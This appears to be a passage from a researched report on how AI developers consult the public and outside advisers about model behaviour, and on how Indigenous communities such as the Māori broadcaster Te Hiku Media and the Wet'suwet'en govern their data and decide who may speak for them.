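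OpenAI has a good reason for refusing tailored political content. Someone ranking four answers to a single request has little reason to think about a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. They might well have changed their minds if they had heard the argument about targeting, but the study did not present it to them. OpenAI also did not show participants its final proposals to check that it had understood them. So it is impossible to tell whether the opinion that OpenAI's review overrode was hasty or considered.

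OpenAI also notes that its sample was small relative to the world's population and that the choice of requests shaped the feedback. The company focused on preferences shared across the whole group and left disagreements for later work. Some of the answers participants judged came from a model that predated OpenAI's newer approach to safety, so they did not reflect how its current models behaved.

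The study produced a revised text. Unlike Huang and colleagues, OpenAI did not train two versions of a model to see what difference the participants had made. In March 2026, OpenAI said that it had made many changes to the Spec in response to public feedback of all kinds, including comment forms and published criticism. It named public feedback as one of four regular reasons for updates, along with problems found internally, changes in policy, and new products or capabilities.

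### Recording people's reasons

A ranking shows which answer someone preferred but not why. They might have preferred its length, its tone or its position on a moral question. CoVal, a dataset OpenAI researchers released in January 2026, is intended to capture these reasons. It comes from the same participants and requests, but it records what the participants wanted an answer to do or avoid.

After ranking the four answers, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. Language models then filtered out entries that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, which left 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. Hitzig and colleagues published these in two forms. The full version keeps every usable criterion, about 15 for each request, even where they conflict. The core version normally has four for each request, which language models and human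 reviewers distilled from the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with each other.

One imaginary user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Under the full version's criteria, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it, and should include the Islamic context that explains why people there practise and accept polygyny. The core version contains neither criterion. It requires a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. All four requirements are reasonable, but the omitted criterion on Islamic context came closest to describing how the people concerned see polygyny.

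In another case, a parent wanted help telling a child what the family believes about homosexuality. Two of the core criteria are that the model should not express personal opinions and that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Parents in a conservative religious community might object to the second, because they asked for help explaining their own beliefs. Gay people who grew up in such communities might think it the most important of the four. An average over 1,000 people in 19 countries can show a developer that this dispute exists but cannot settle it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

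The researchers also turned the criteria into a score for any new answer. In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and the total is divided by the highest score an answer could achieve. The fourth root gives extra weight to criteria that more people rated, but not much. A criterion that 16 people rated +5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. So does a criterion that one participant wrote and rated +10, since other participants never saw it. Other ways of adding up the ratings would favour different answers, and the researchers released the raw data partly so that others could try them.

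To test the scores, the researchers showed new answers to 982 people, including 685 who had taken part before and 297 new participants from 31 countries. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, ordering about three-quarters of the pairs correctly. They are therefore a fair guide to what the average participant prefers, but much less reliable for individuals.

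OpenAI's GPT-5 models generally satisfied at least two of the four core criteria. An internal version that complies more readily with harmful requests scored lowest. CoVal did not change any model's behaviour. Hitzig and colleagues offer it as a tool for diagnosis and debate, and they note that a higher score is not always better, because participants may want things that conflict with safety or intellectual freedom. A community with its own institutions could use the method to write its own criteria and check how far a model meets them, without a developer's invitation.

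### Letting participants talk to each other

Participants in these studies voted, ranked and rated, but did not discuss the questions. Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a more deliberative format. In October 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material on AI chatbots, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. Participants answered the same survey before and after, so that the organisers could see whether discussion had changed their views. Most accepted human-like chatbots, provided that users were told.

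Participants in Meta's format hear arguments they had not considered, which addresses one weakness of OpenAI's study. But the format gives them no more power over the outcome, because Meta decided what to do with the survey results.

### Who had a say in Claude's constitution?

Anthropic's approach to outside input has changed since the 2023 experiment. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which replaced the list of short principles with a long document that explains the reasoning behind them. Anthropic names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by three colleagues, several Claude models and many other contributors. It thanks external reviewers for "valuable contributions and feedback". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 15 reviewers, including two Catholic clergy: Brendan McGuire, a pastor in California with a master's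 degree in computer science and mathematics, and Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop who has worked in moral theology.

These reviewers probably each had more influence than any survey participant, because they could comment on a draft of the document itself, and a good comment can change a paragraph. But Anthropic chose them and describes them as advisers. A bishop's authority in his church does not mean the church asked him to approve the text on its behalf.

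After publication, Anthropic began meeting religious and philosophical thinkers. At the end of March, about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders spent two days at its San Francisco headquarters, according to Brussels Signal (2026). They discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of self-harm. Those who spoke to *The Washington Post* were convinced that the company's interest was genuine. Scientific American reported a meeting in late April with participants from traditions including Judaism, Hinduism, Sikhism, Mormonism and the Greek Orthodox Church. In May, Anthropic and OpenAI met religious groups at a round table called the "Faith-AI Covenant", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), which also reported that advocates of AI regulation were sceptical of the event.

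Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups had been involved by May. The company said that it was looking for careful thinking about how good character forms and did not want to align Claude with any one tradition. The talks had already produced "ideas to experiment with". Anthropic was asking for information and opinions, and did not ask Sikhs, for example, to accept or reject what Claude says about Sikhism.

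Some criticism concerns the atmosphere of these meetings. The Cosmos Institute reported that some participants received bound copies of the constitution, which several thought had been designed to look like scripture. It also described people becoming visibly shaken during a discussion of whether a model facing shutdown is more like a tool or a dying creature. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Scientific American that religious language around AI can encourage a tribal mentality and make honest conversation harder. Her worry also applies when a company cites the meetings as evidence, because outsiders may assume that the faiths of the clergy who attended have endorsed the product.

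By August 2026, Anthropic was taking advice on a rewrite of Claude's constitution. In *My recent visit to Anthropic* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen described a two-day session for a small invited group, which he said spent serious time with key decision-makers. Cowen urged the company to borrow from case law, in which rules develop through decisions on particular disputes. He also suggested that a panel of varied AI models check whether Claude follows its constitution and report concerns to a board of human adjudicators. The board would work like an independent judiciary, with authority over changes and remedies.

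That last suggestion would give people other than the authors a power to decide, which none of the consultations had offered. Lawfare identified the same gap, observing that AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process that signals the consent of the governed, and that no independent body settles disputes over what they mean. In a talk at Yale Law School, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, Carlsmith (2026), one of the lead authors, argued that publishing a constitution lets people see what a company intends, react to it and hold the company to account. He added that such documents might in future be subject to "more official democratic processes".

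Anthropic has also consulted its users on a far larger scale. In March 2026 it published a study in which nearly 81,000 of them described how they use AI, what they hope it will make possible and what they fear. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says they lived in 159 countries. The company's research team says in *Societal Impacts* that it uses what it learns from such work to change Claude's behaviour, create new evaluations and improve products.

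The study had 80 times as many participants as the 2023 experiment, so it can reveal needs that a small sample would miss. But it left out people who don't use Claude, and its questions were about AI in general. A worker in Colombia said that AI had allowed them to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic can learn something about what people value from that answer, but it doesn't help the company choose between two defaults on which communities disagree.

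### The schemes compared

The table sets out the same five steps for each of the Anthropic and OpenAI schemes.

| Scheme | Who took part | What they saw | How answers became rules or data | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults supplied by a survey company | Statements by other participants and the researchers | Researchers selected, merged and reworded statements | The researchers and Anthropic | A research model with lower measured bias; one principle added to Claude's constitution |
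| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 5 to 20 chosen requests, each with four answers | A reasoning model and a researcher drafted changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal review | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| CoVal, 2026 | The same participants, plus 297 new ones for testing | The same requests, with criteria to rate | Language models filtered and merged criteria, with human review | OpenAI's researchers | A public dataset; no model |
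| Anthropic's reviewers and meetings, to August 2026 | 15 named reviewers; invited clergy, scholars and others | The constitution, or questions about Claude's character | Anthropic's staff considered comments and ideas | Anthropic | Contributions to the text and ideas for experiments |
| Anthropic's user study, 2026 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Questions about their uses, hopes and fears | Anthropic's researchers analysed the answers | Anthropic | Findings that Anthropic says inform Claude's behaviour |

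## How do Indigenous communities control AI built on their languages and knowledge?

In the schemes described so far, the developer held the model and kept the final decision about it. Some Indigenous communities instead hold recordings of their language or have built their own AI tools, and outsiders have to ask them for access. If such a community refuses, the developer does not get the recordings, so the community's permission is an authorisation in the full sense.

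### From radio archive to speech model

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It started as a radio station in 1990 and belongs collectively to five *iwi*, or tribes. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) describes how its archive grew out of ordinary broadcasting. Presenters interviewed elders who were native speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Staff also recorded community meetings with tape recorders and later video cameras, and nobody made the early recordings with AI in mind.

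In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that committed the station, Te Hiku, to digital work. They confirmed that its purpose was to pass on the Māori of their own region. Te Hiku then digitised thousands of hours of audio, but transcribing it by hand was slow. In 2018, it used a government grant to start teaching computers the language. Dragonfly Data Science, a local company, helped it build an automatic transcription tool, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

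The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, reported in 2025 that Te Hiku builds its models only from material that people contributed with full consent, including about 1,000 hours of recordings of Māori speakers. But elders interviewed in the 1990s could hardly have agreed to the use of their interviews for speech recognition, and many have since died. For the older recordings, Te Hiku's authority seems to rest on the 2013 resolutions and on the trust it built over decades of local broadcasting.

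### What the licence permits and forbids

Te Hiku describes itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings rather than their owner. It does not release them openly, and it considers each request for access under Māori custom. It argues that open data would mostly help outsiders, because few Māori have the resources to benefit from it.

Te Hiku Media has written this position into a series of guardianship licences. One of them, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, covers Papa Reo, the platform through which other organisations' software can use its language tools. Applicants may get access if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. They must also sign a legally binding agreement, as the Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai (2024) explained in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. They may not use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to mine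 Māori data, or to build collections of Māori text or speech. Without the last ban, a company that could not get the archive might run other Māori recordings through the tools and train a rival model on the transcripts.

Users' rights over the data they share depend on the tool. An organisation that sends its own recordings to Papa Reo remains their guardian and decides whether Te Hiku Media may learn from them. With Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of whatever users share and may use it to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit its values and the revival of the language.

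Indigenous communities' control over AI built on their languages and knowledge depends mainly on contracts. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty (the authority of Māori over data from and about them) and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights. These contracts therefore bind only those who sign them, not a company that scrapes Māori websites without signing one.

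### Which requests Te Hiku refused

After Te Hiku built its speech recogniser, large technology companies tried to buy the rights to its language data. Te Hiku turned them down, according to Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*.

In another case, the US translation company Lionbridge asked Māori speakers and academics directly, rather than through Te Hiku, for voice recordings to develop real-time translation. Te Hiku's team regarded this as "indigenous data theft", according to the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. But Te Hiku could only campaign against the request, because any speaker was free to accept it. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori commentator on technology, praised Te Hiku's work but said it had a conflict of interest in speaking out against Lionbridge. Te Hiku was building speech tools too, and would have one fewer possible competitor if speakers refused Lionbridge.

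### How well the system works, and to whom Te Hiku answers

Te Hiku's speech recogniser, released in 2021, is 92 per cent accurate, according to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*. If that figure counts words, as is usual, the recogniser gets about eight in a hundred wrong. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, cites *Time* magazine's claim that the recogniser outperformed similar attempts by major technology companies. That is impressive for a small broadcaster, but the comparison is at least two years old and general models have improved greatly since.

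Te Hiku answers to the five tribes through their trustees, and it credits elders with guiding its work. It also depends on the state for money. RNZ, the public broadcaster, reports that a government ministry is funding Papa Reo for seven years from 2020. The tribes' ownership gives Te Hiku a much clearer mandate than a company could claim, but the five tribes are all from one region, and te reo belongs to all Māori.

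### The Lakota dispute

The experience of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation straddles North and South Dakota, shows what can happen when someone else keeps a community's recordings. Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, who are not Native, founded the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit that publishes dictionaries, apps and teaching materials. Schafer (2024) reported for the Indigenous news outlet ICT that Ullrich began working with Delores Taken Alive, an elder and fluent speaker, in 2005.

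After she died in 2020, her grandson Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, asked for the recordings of her voice. He says Ullrich told him that he could not share them without a grant. Taken Alive started posting his own lessons online and soon received a copyright notice. Recordings and textbooks can be copyrighted, even though a language cannot. According to the law review article *Speaking Authorship*, the consortium registered the copyrights in its name alone. Members of the tribe now need its permission, and may have to pay, to use the works, including recordings of their own relatives.

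The tribal council banned the consortium from the reservation in 2022 and resolved in October 2024 to sue for the recordings and anything derived from them. It has since sued in its own court, claiming that the consortium broke its consultant agreements and the tribe's 2015 Cultural Resource Code. The consortium's lawyers, mctlaw, argue in *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit* that the contract claims are too old and that the code cannot apply to events before it existed. They also say that the speakers took part voluntarily, were paid or offered payment, and allowed educational use of the recordings. They say the tribe's reading of the code would give the tribe ownership of every story, song or interview that a member creates on the reservation.

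That last objection has some force, because such a broad rule would take away a storyteller's control of her own work. But a speaker who agreed to help make school materials did not necessarily agree that, after her death, her family would have to ask a company for recordings of her voice. The consortium, most of whose directors are Native, says on its website that it is working to transfer the data to tribal ownership. The Lakota are divided. Nine tribes in the region wrote in support of Taken Alive when the consortium tried to have his teaching licence revoked, but the Oglala Sioux Tribe, which has supported the consortium in the past, did not.

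The dispute's outcome could affect who can train AI on the recordings, though the dispute is not about AI. Whoever holds the copyright can license the recordings to a developer, and a tribe without copies cannot train its own model on them.

### What OCAP and CARE let a community decide

Two sets of general principles cover Indigenous control of data. OCAP comes from First Nations in Canada and stands for ownership, control, access and possession. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty & OCAP Principles* (2026) describes it as an assertion that First Nations collectively own data about themselves and have authority over it from collection onwards. CARE, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

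| Principle | What the community decides |
|---|---|
| Ownership (OCAP) | What happens to information that belongs to it collectively, much as a person decides about her own personal information |
| Control (OCAP) | How others collect, use and share the information, from the first plan to the final result |
| Access (OCAP) | Who else may see the information; the community itself may see it wherever it is held |
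| Possession (OCAP) | Where the files are physically kept, and who looks after them |
| Collective benefit (CARE) | What it should gain from the use of its data |
| Authority to control (CARE) | Which of its institutions govern the data, and by what rules |
| Responsibility (CARE) | What data users must do to support its self-determination, and how they account for it |
| Ethics (CARE) | Which harms and benefits matter, by its own values, including in future uses |

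Possession matters most in practice, because whoever has the files can enforce the other decisions without going to court. Taken Alive had neither access nor possession. Kukutai describes stronger protection at Āhau, a Māori company whose app lets families record their genealogies. The app keeps the records encrypted on the families' devices or on a computer their kinship group runs, so the company has no copy to sell.

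CARE mostly sets duties for the people who use the data. A company could share its profits, report on its work and avoid obvious harms while still making every decision itself. Only CARE's "authority to control" principle rules that out. Neither set of principles is law, so a community has to get them into a contract, a research permit or its own legislation.

When others already hold the material, communities can attach labels to it. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in the north-eastern United States, have labelled their 1890 wax cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress with their conditions for access and use. Kukutai notes that such labels are not legally enforceable, though they help institutions that want to do the right thing. They also work only if they stay with the data. *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard*, from the Native Nations Institute, presents a standard from the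 engineering body IEEE for recording the origin of Indigenous data, including data for machine learning.

### UNESCO's work on shared governance

In July 2026, UNESCO (the UN agency for culture and education), Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, invited applications to a programme for Indigenous "data commons". In a data commons, a community decides collectively how others may use its data and ensures that it receives the benefits, according to The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*. The programme offers six months of training and mentoring. Teams then present proposals to possible funders. The partners promise that they will not themselves collect or use data about Indigenous communities.

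The application form, *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, shows how hard it is to check a community's support from outside. Applicants who are not Indigenous must show that a community backs them, through a letter from an Indigenous leader, an agreement with a governing body or evidence of free, prior and informed consent. They can also be vetted by an expert whom the programme's steering committee recognises, but an expert cannot consent for a community. Applicants who identify as Indigenous need not show this backing, although their identity alone does not give them authority to act for a people. The call appeared on 23 July, according to The GovLab, and closed on 14 August. Three weeks is very little time for a community to decide through its own meetings, though applicants could submit a draft letter first.

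These are modest faults in a training programme that takes no data from anyone, but they would matter more if a developer later treated selection for the programme as proof of consent. In *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Verhulst, Harris and colleagues report a related worry that standard governance models can become a means of pressure from above. The worry came from a webinar that The GovLab held with Indigenous experts in August.

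### What Indigenous leaders asked for in 2026

At the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig urged Māori to keep their data out of the hands of large technology companies. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that her community is considering how to bring back data that others have already taken and host it on its own land. *A language is not an event* (AIthropology Lab, 2026), which draws on the work of the Mexican writer Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, reports the more basic demand that speakers decide together whether their language enters an AI model at all before anyone discusses terms.

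Some calls for Indigenous control of AI go beyond data. Tukaki's *Who Owns the Future?* (2026) reports that Dan Te Whenua Walker, a Māori technology leader, wanted communities to help shape AI, not merely consume it. Traci Morris, who directs the Tribal Nations Policy Institute in the United States, told investors in November that tribal digital sovereignty covers models, code, contracts and data centres as well as data. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* lists free, prior and informed consent among the expectations wherever a project has impacts. For some leaders, the most urgent impacts are physical because large data centres need a lot of land, energy and water, as Gabay (2026) reported in *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands*.

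### How far this control reaches

A community that builds its own model can set the model's defaults. Te Hiku can decide which dialect its synthetic voice speaks and whose recordings it uses. Te Hiku has no such control over ChatGPT, which writes fluent te reo Māori in the standard form that schools teach, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026). Te Hiku's licences do not affect what ChatGPT writes about Māori ancestors or ceremonies. Te Hiku also cannot recall text that a developer has already scraped and used for training.

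Control of an archive still gives a community some influence over general models, because developers want material that isn't online. Te Hiku's archive has regional idioms and the voices of elders, which a model trained on standard Māori would handle less well. Te Hiku could offer this material in return for a promise about the model's behaviour, for example that it won't tell certain stories. This works only while the material is scarce and the developer wants it. A people whose stories anthropologists published a century ago has much less to bargain with, even if it objects just as strongly.

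### Could strict control harm the language?

Strict control could leave a language worse off. The blog post *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?* warns that languages may become irrelevant if everyone uses a model that lacks them. Bad translation can also be dangerous. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken, which a model might translate as having "thrown away water".

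The coalition in Pollard's report has 60 members, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. Its joint commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for gathering data with consent and opening non-proprietary data to every builder. Te Hiku rejects open release, so a community that shares its view could accept the aim of gathering data with consent but refuse the aim of opening it to every builder.

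Supporters of community control reply that handing over data does not guarantee a better service. In 2017, a campaign by Google, Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission gathered more than 67,000 place names for an app to help people pronounce them. According to Waatea News (2022), Google then told its partners that it could not deliver the tool because its voice platform could not recognise te reo Māori. Te Hiku later built a working recogniser from a fairly small archive. Te Hiku also lets outsiders use its tools on its terms, so community control does not have to mean secrecy.

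The reply is convincing for te reo Māori but less so for many other languages. Te Hiku had state funding and three decades of recordings, and te reo is an official language that about 30 per cent of New Zealanders can speak more than a few words of. A people with a few dozen elderly speakers and no archive may have to choose between accepting a developer's help and having no speech tools. Google's failure was also nine years ago, and general models can now handle many languages they once could not.

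A community can limit what its speakers lose when it withholds data by giving different permissions for different material. It could let any developer train on everyday speech and medical vocabulary but keep ceremonial recordings for its own use. Mozilla Data Collective, a platform on which communities share language data on their own terms, could suit the material it shares. But if the community withholds everything, speakers who would have liked a better translator at the clinic go without one, whether or not they agreed with the decision.

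## Who may speak for a community?

Te Hiku could turn companies down because five tribes own it and it answers to their trustees. Under the principle of free, prior and informed consent, any people should likewise act through its own institutions, with representatives it chooses by its own procedures, as Article 18 of the UN Declaration provides.

An outsider must then find out what those institutions are. *Implementing free, prior, and informed consent (FPIC)* (2018), a Forest Stewardship Council discussion paper on certifying timber, advises a company to examine and record how a community makes decisions before it tells the community's institutions about its plans. This is good advice if members agree on which institutions are theirs. If they disagree, the company can't settle the matter by asking them, because it doesn't know whose answer would count.

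### Two governments and one pipeline

The Wet'suwet'en, an Indigenous people in northern British Columbia, have two systems of government. In the older one, 13 houses hold the territory. A house is a kinship group whose membership passes through the mother's line, and its head chief has a hereditary title. The Canadian state added the newer system under the Indian Act of 1876. It consists of five bands, each with an elected chief and council.

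In 2012 Coastal GasLink, a subsidiary of TC Energy, began the approval process for a 670-kilometre gas pipeline to an export terminal on the Pacific coast. The route crossed Wet'suwet'en territory. All five Wet'suwet'en band councils signed benefit agreements with the company and the province, according to the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Coastal GasLink Pipeline Ltd. v. Huson* (2019). The company made similar agreements with every other elected band on the route, 20 in all, and expected to pay them more than C$338 million over the project's life. That figure excluded contracts. The business arm of one band, which had 255 members, joined a partnership that won a contract for workers' camps worth about C$75 million.

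Most of the hereditary chiefs act through the Office of the Wet'suwet'en, which has opposed the pipeline since 2014 on behalf of 12 of the 13 houses. It suggested another route, but the company rejected it as more expensive, too close to towns and worse for the environment. The remaining house, Dark House, also opposed the pipeline and refused to join the formal consultation. Its spokesperson, Freda Huson, had helped set up gates on a bridge in about 2012. Anyone crossing had to go through what the group called a "free, prior and informed consent protocol".

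The chiefs base their claim on Aboriginal title, a right to land under Canadian law that comes from a people's occupation of it before the Crown asserted sovereignty. Hereditary chiefs, not band councils, brought the leading case, *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada set out what Aboriginal title includes and held that the province had no power to extinguish it. But the court ordered a new trial instead of deciding whether the Wet'suwet'en hold title, and that trial has never taken place. The pipeline's opponents argue that band councils have authority only over their reserves, which are much smaller than the territory the houses claim.

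The councils dispute this. They also say that the Office avoided project agreements for fear of weakening its title claim, which left the councils to secure benefits from the pipeline for the Wet'suwet'en. That is a good reason for somebody to negotiate benefits, but it doesn't show that the councils could consent to a pipeline outside the reserves.

The people did not divide neatly into two camps. Huson was herself an elected member of a band council. A descendant of Na'Moks, one of the hereditary chiefs who opposed the pipeline, managed a company with a contract to clear land for it. Some members disputed who held certain hereditary titles. Theresa Tait-Day, who says she is a hereditary chief, told the court that "a few House Chiefs cannot make decisions for our nation" and that the nation had no process for deciding as a whole. She belonged to a new coalition of chiefs, which the pipeline's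 opponents saw as the company's way of bypassing the houses.

### How officials and judges chose between them

British Columbia's environmental regulator at first avoided choosing who spoke for the community. In 2012 it ordered the company to consult the Office, Dark House and all five bands. Consultation can include everyone because it doesn't require a single answer. When the answers conflicted, the province issued the permits anyway.

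The court also avoided the choice. On 31 December 2019, the judge granted the company an injunction against the blockades. She found the Wet'suwet'en "deeply divided" over the pipeline and could not tell whether the newer groups were part of the evolution of Wet'suwet'en government or an attempt to bypass it. She wrote that the constitutional questions needed a trial. She also held that Wet'suwet'en law exists in its own right but has no effect in Canadian law until a treaty, a statute or a court declaration recognises it. Meanwhile, the injunction allowed construction to continue, so the practical result for the chiefs was much the same as if they had lost on the open question.

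Lawyers read the ruling differently. *Court Finds Indigenous Law Not a Defence to an Injunction*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, takes the ruling to confirm that the authorised band council speaks for a First Nation. The judge was more cautious. She noted that the reach of each system was in dispute and declined to resolve it. OKT Law's *The B.C. Supreme Court’s decision in Coastal GasLink* criticises her for repeatedly mentioning the company's agreements with band councils when the houses were the ones claiming title.

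Early in 2020 police enforced the injunction, and supporters of the chiefs blocked railways across Canada. That May, the federal and provincial governments signed a memorandum with the hereditary chiefs recognising that the houses hold Wet'suwet'en rights and title under their own system of government. The elected chiefs of four bands protested that the negotiators had left them out. The memorandum did not cover the pipeline, for which the province had already signed benefit agreements with the bands. Yet the province now acknowledged that the houses hold whatever title the Wet'suwet'en have to the land the pipeline crosses.

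The pipeline began commercial operation in November 2024. Dsta'hyl, who assists the head of a house of about 140 members, was one of the chiefs who resisted it. According to Overstall's *Case Comment* (2025), his house had appointed him at a public feast, and in 2021 the houses of his clan decided together to disable the pipeline builders' equipment and named him and another chief to do it. He warned the company and the police, took the batteries out of an excavator and other machines, and admitted it at once, as Wet'suwet'en law required. A Canadian court convicted him of criminal contempt in 2024 and sentenced him to 60 days of house arrest. He appealed. Few representatives could show such a precise mandate, but the court gave it no legal effect.

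The dispute has since shifted to the export terminal. PBI-Canada (2026), a human rights group, reports that Na'Moks spoke in Ottawa in April 2026 against a second phase of the terminal, and that its backers made their final investment decision in September. No court has yet decided whether the Wet'suwet'en hold title.

Governments can work with hereditary chiefs. In the same region, the Gitanyow hereditary chiefs and the province agreed on a land-use plan in 2012, after a court declared that the province had not consulted the chiefs properly. Overstall reports that the operators of the area's two surviving sawmills cut a good proportion of their timber under the plan and appreciate its clear rules on where and how to log.

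### Knowledge that many communities share

In the late 1990s, a project in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, raised the question of who could license knowledge shared by people in a great many villages. Unlike the land a pipeline crosses, this knowledge could not be marked on a map. The project is the closest precedent for training AI on a shared culture.

The anthropologists Brent and Elois Ann Berlin, of the University of Georgia, led the project, which began in 1998 with about $2.5 million from the US government. Their partners were ECOSUR, a Mexican research centre, and Molecular Nature Limited, a small Welsh company. They planned to collect plants the highland Maya use as medicines and test them for compounds that might become drugs, a practice known as bioprospecting. A trust would receive part of any income and spend it on highland communities, including those that had not taken part.

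The researchers asked for consent village by village. They explained the project at local meetings, partly through a play in Maya languages, and more than 40 communities agreed. This was careful work by the standard that a people acts through its own institutions, because highland villages make decisions in their own assemblies.

In 1999 COMPITCH, a council of organisations of traditional healers and midwives, publicly opposed the project. It argued that knowledge of the plants belonged to the Maya in common, so no village could license it for the others. It called for a halt to bioprospecting in Chiapas until Indigenous people had proper rules and enough information to decide. RAFI, an international campaign group, took up the case and accused the researchers of biopiracy.

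The Berlins defended themselves in *Community Autonomy and the Maya ICBG Project in Chiapas, Mexico* (2004), arguing that outside campaigners and healers' organisations had overridden decisions that the communities were entitled to make. They said the villages had given those organisations no mandate, and that much of the plant knowledge belonged to ordinary families rather than healers. Mexican law was little help because it required consent from whoever owned or occupied the land where a plant grew, and the dispute was over knowledge of the plant's uses. The government refused a permit to collect plants for biotechnology, ECOSUR withdrew, and the US funders ended the project in November 2001.

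I find it hard to fault either side's criticism of the other.

 

COMPITCH had no authority to stop a village from sharing its plants, but no village had the authority to license knowledge it shared with its neighbours. If one village's permission is enough, a company can go to the most willing village, and the others lose their bargaining power. If every village must agree, a single refusal ends the project, even though 40 or more villages wanted it. A body with a mandate from all the highland Maya could have avoided both outcomes, but none existed.

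A developer that licenses folk tales from one village would face the same difficulty. Its position is easier in one respect, because the neighbours could still tell their tales or license them to someone else. But the model would retell the tales to anyone who asked, including tales that a neighbouring village keeps from outsiders. The developer could let each village license recordings of its own speakers, but require joint consent for tales that the whole region shares. It would have to ask the neighbours, as well as the village, which tales are shared.

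The Navajo Nation, in the south-western United States, has combined the two kinds of authority that clashed in Chiapas. It has an elected government and two associations of healers who speak with authority on Navajo customs, according to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of community members. The healers were deeply involved in the discussions that led the Nation's government to impose a moratorium on genetic research.

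### Members who live elsewhere

Even an undisputed government may not have authority over most of its people. *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention* explains that a tribe in the United States can approve or reject every part of a research project within its jurisdiction, including the use of data without names. But about 71 per cent of tribal citizens live outside tribal lands. If a hospital in Seattle recruits some of them for a genetic study, it is unclear whose approval the hospital needs.

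In *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*, Beans, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report how 36 specialists approached this problem. The specialists, who had experience in fields such as bioethics, genetics, public policy and law, met online for three sessions in March and April 2021. Many of them started from solidarity, by which they meant a tribe's duty to care for its members wherever they live. As in the Havasupai case, a few volunteers in the city could expose the whole tribe.

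The participants suggested several arrangements. A tribal council could take a position on a study and tell its urban members, who would then decide for themselves. Organisations that serve Native people in cities could review research there, under agreements based on treaty rights. The board of a data trust could supervise how researchers use the data. One participant wanted the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to act as the regulator, and the group thought the agency should intervene when researchers it funds collect data without tribal approval.

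These arrangements give the final decision to different people. If the council only advises, each tribal member decides for herself. If the funder steps in whenever a tribe has not approved, the tribe can in effect prevent its members from taking part. An urban health organisation may serve people from dozens of tribes, so it can judge whether a study treats its patients decently but not what any one tribe would accept. The workshop did not settle the matter. Its organisers had invited people for their expertise, so the results show which options experienced people take seriously, but tribes and their urban members might rank those options differently.

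### Four grounds for speaking for others

In these disputes, the familiar grounds for speaking for other people are election, customary office and informal standing. Supporters of citizens' assemblies add selection by lot.

| Ground | Source of the authority | How members can correct it | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Members' votes | They vote for someone else | Outsiders may have designed the office, as Canada did with band councils |
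| Customary office | The community's own law | Through customary procedures, such as withdrawing a title | Members may dispute the title, or want a vote |
| Selection by lot | Whoever set up the lottery and defined the panel's task | They reject the result or get a new panel | Members never chose these people |
| Informal standing | Reputation, knowledge or an audience that listens | They contradict the speaker in public | The audience may pick a speaker it likes |

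A mandate to speak for a community usually covers only certain subjects, so the most democratic representative may not be the right one for every decision. A developer that wanted to retell a Wet'suwet'en house's histories would have good reason to ask that house. If it wanted to build a reading tool for a school on a reserve, the band council would be a more natural choice. A people may also give the decision to a new body, since neither system of government was developed to deal with chatbots.

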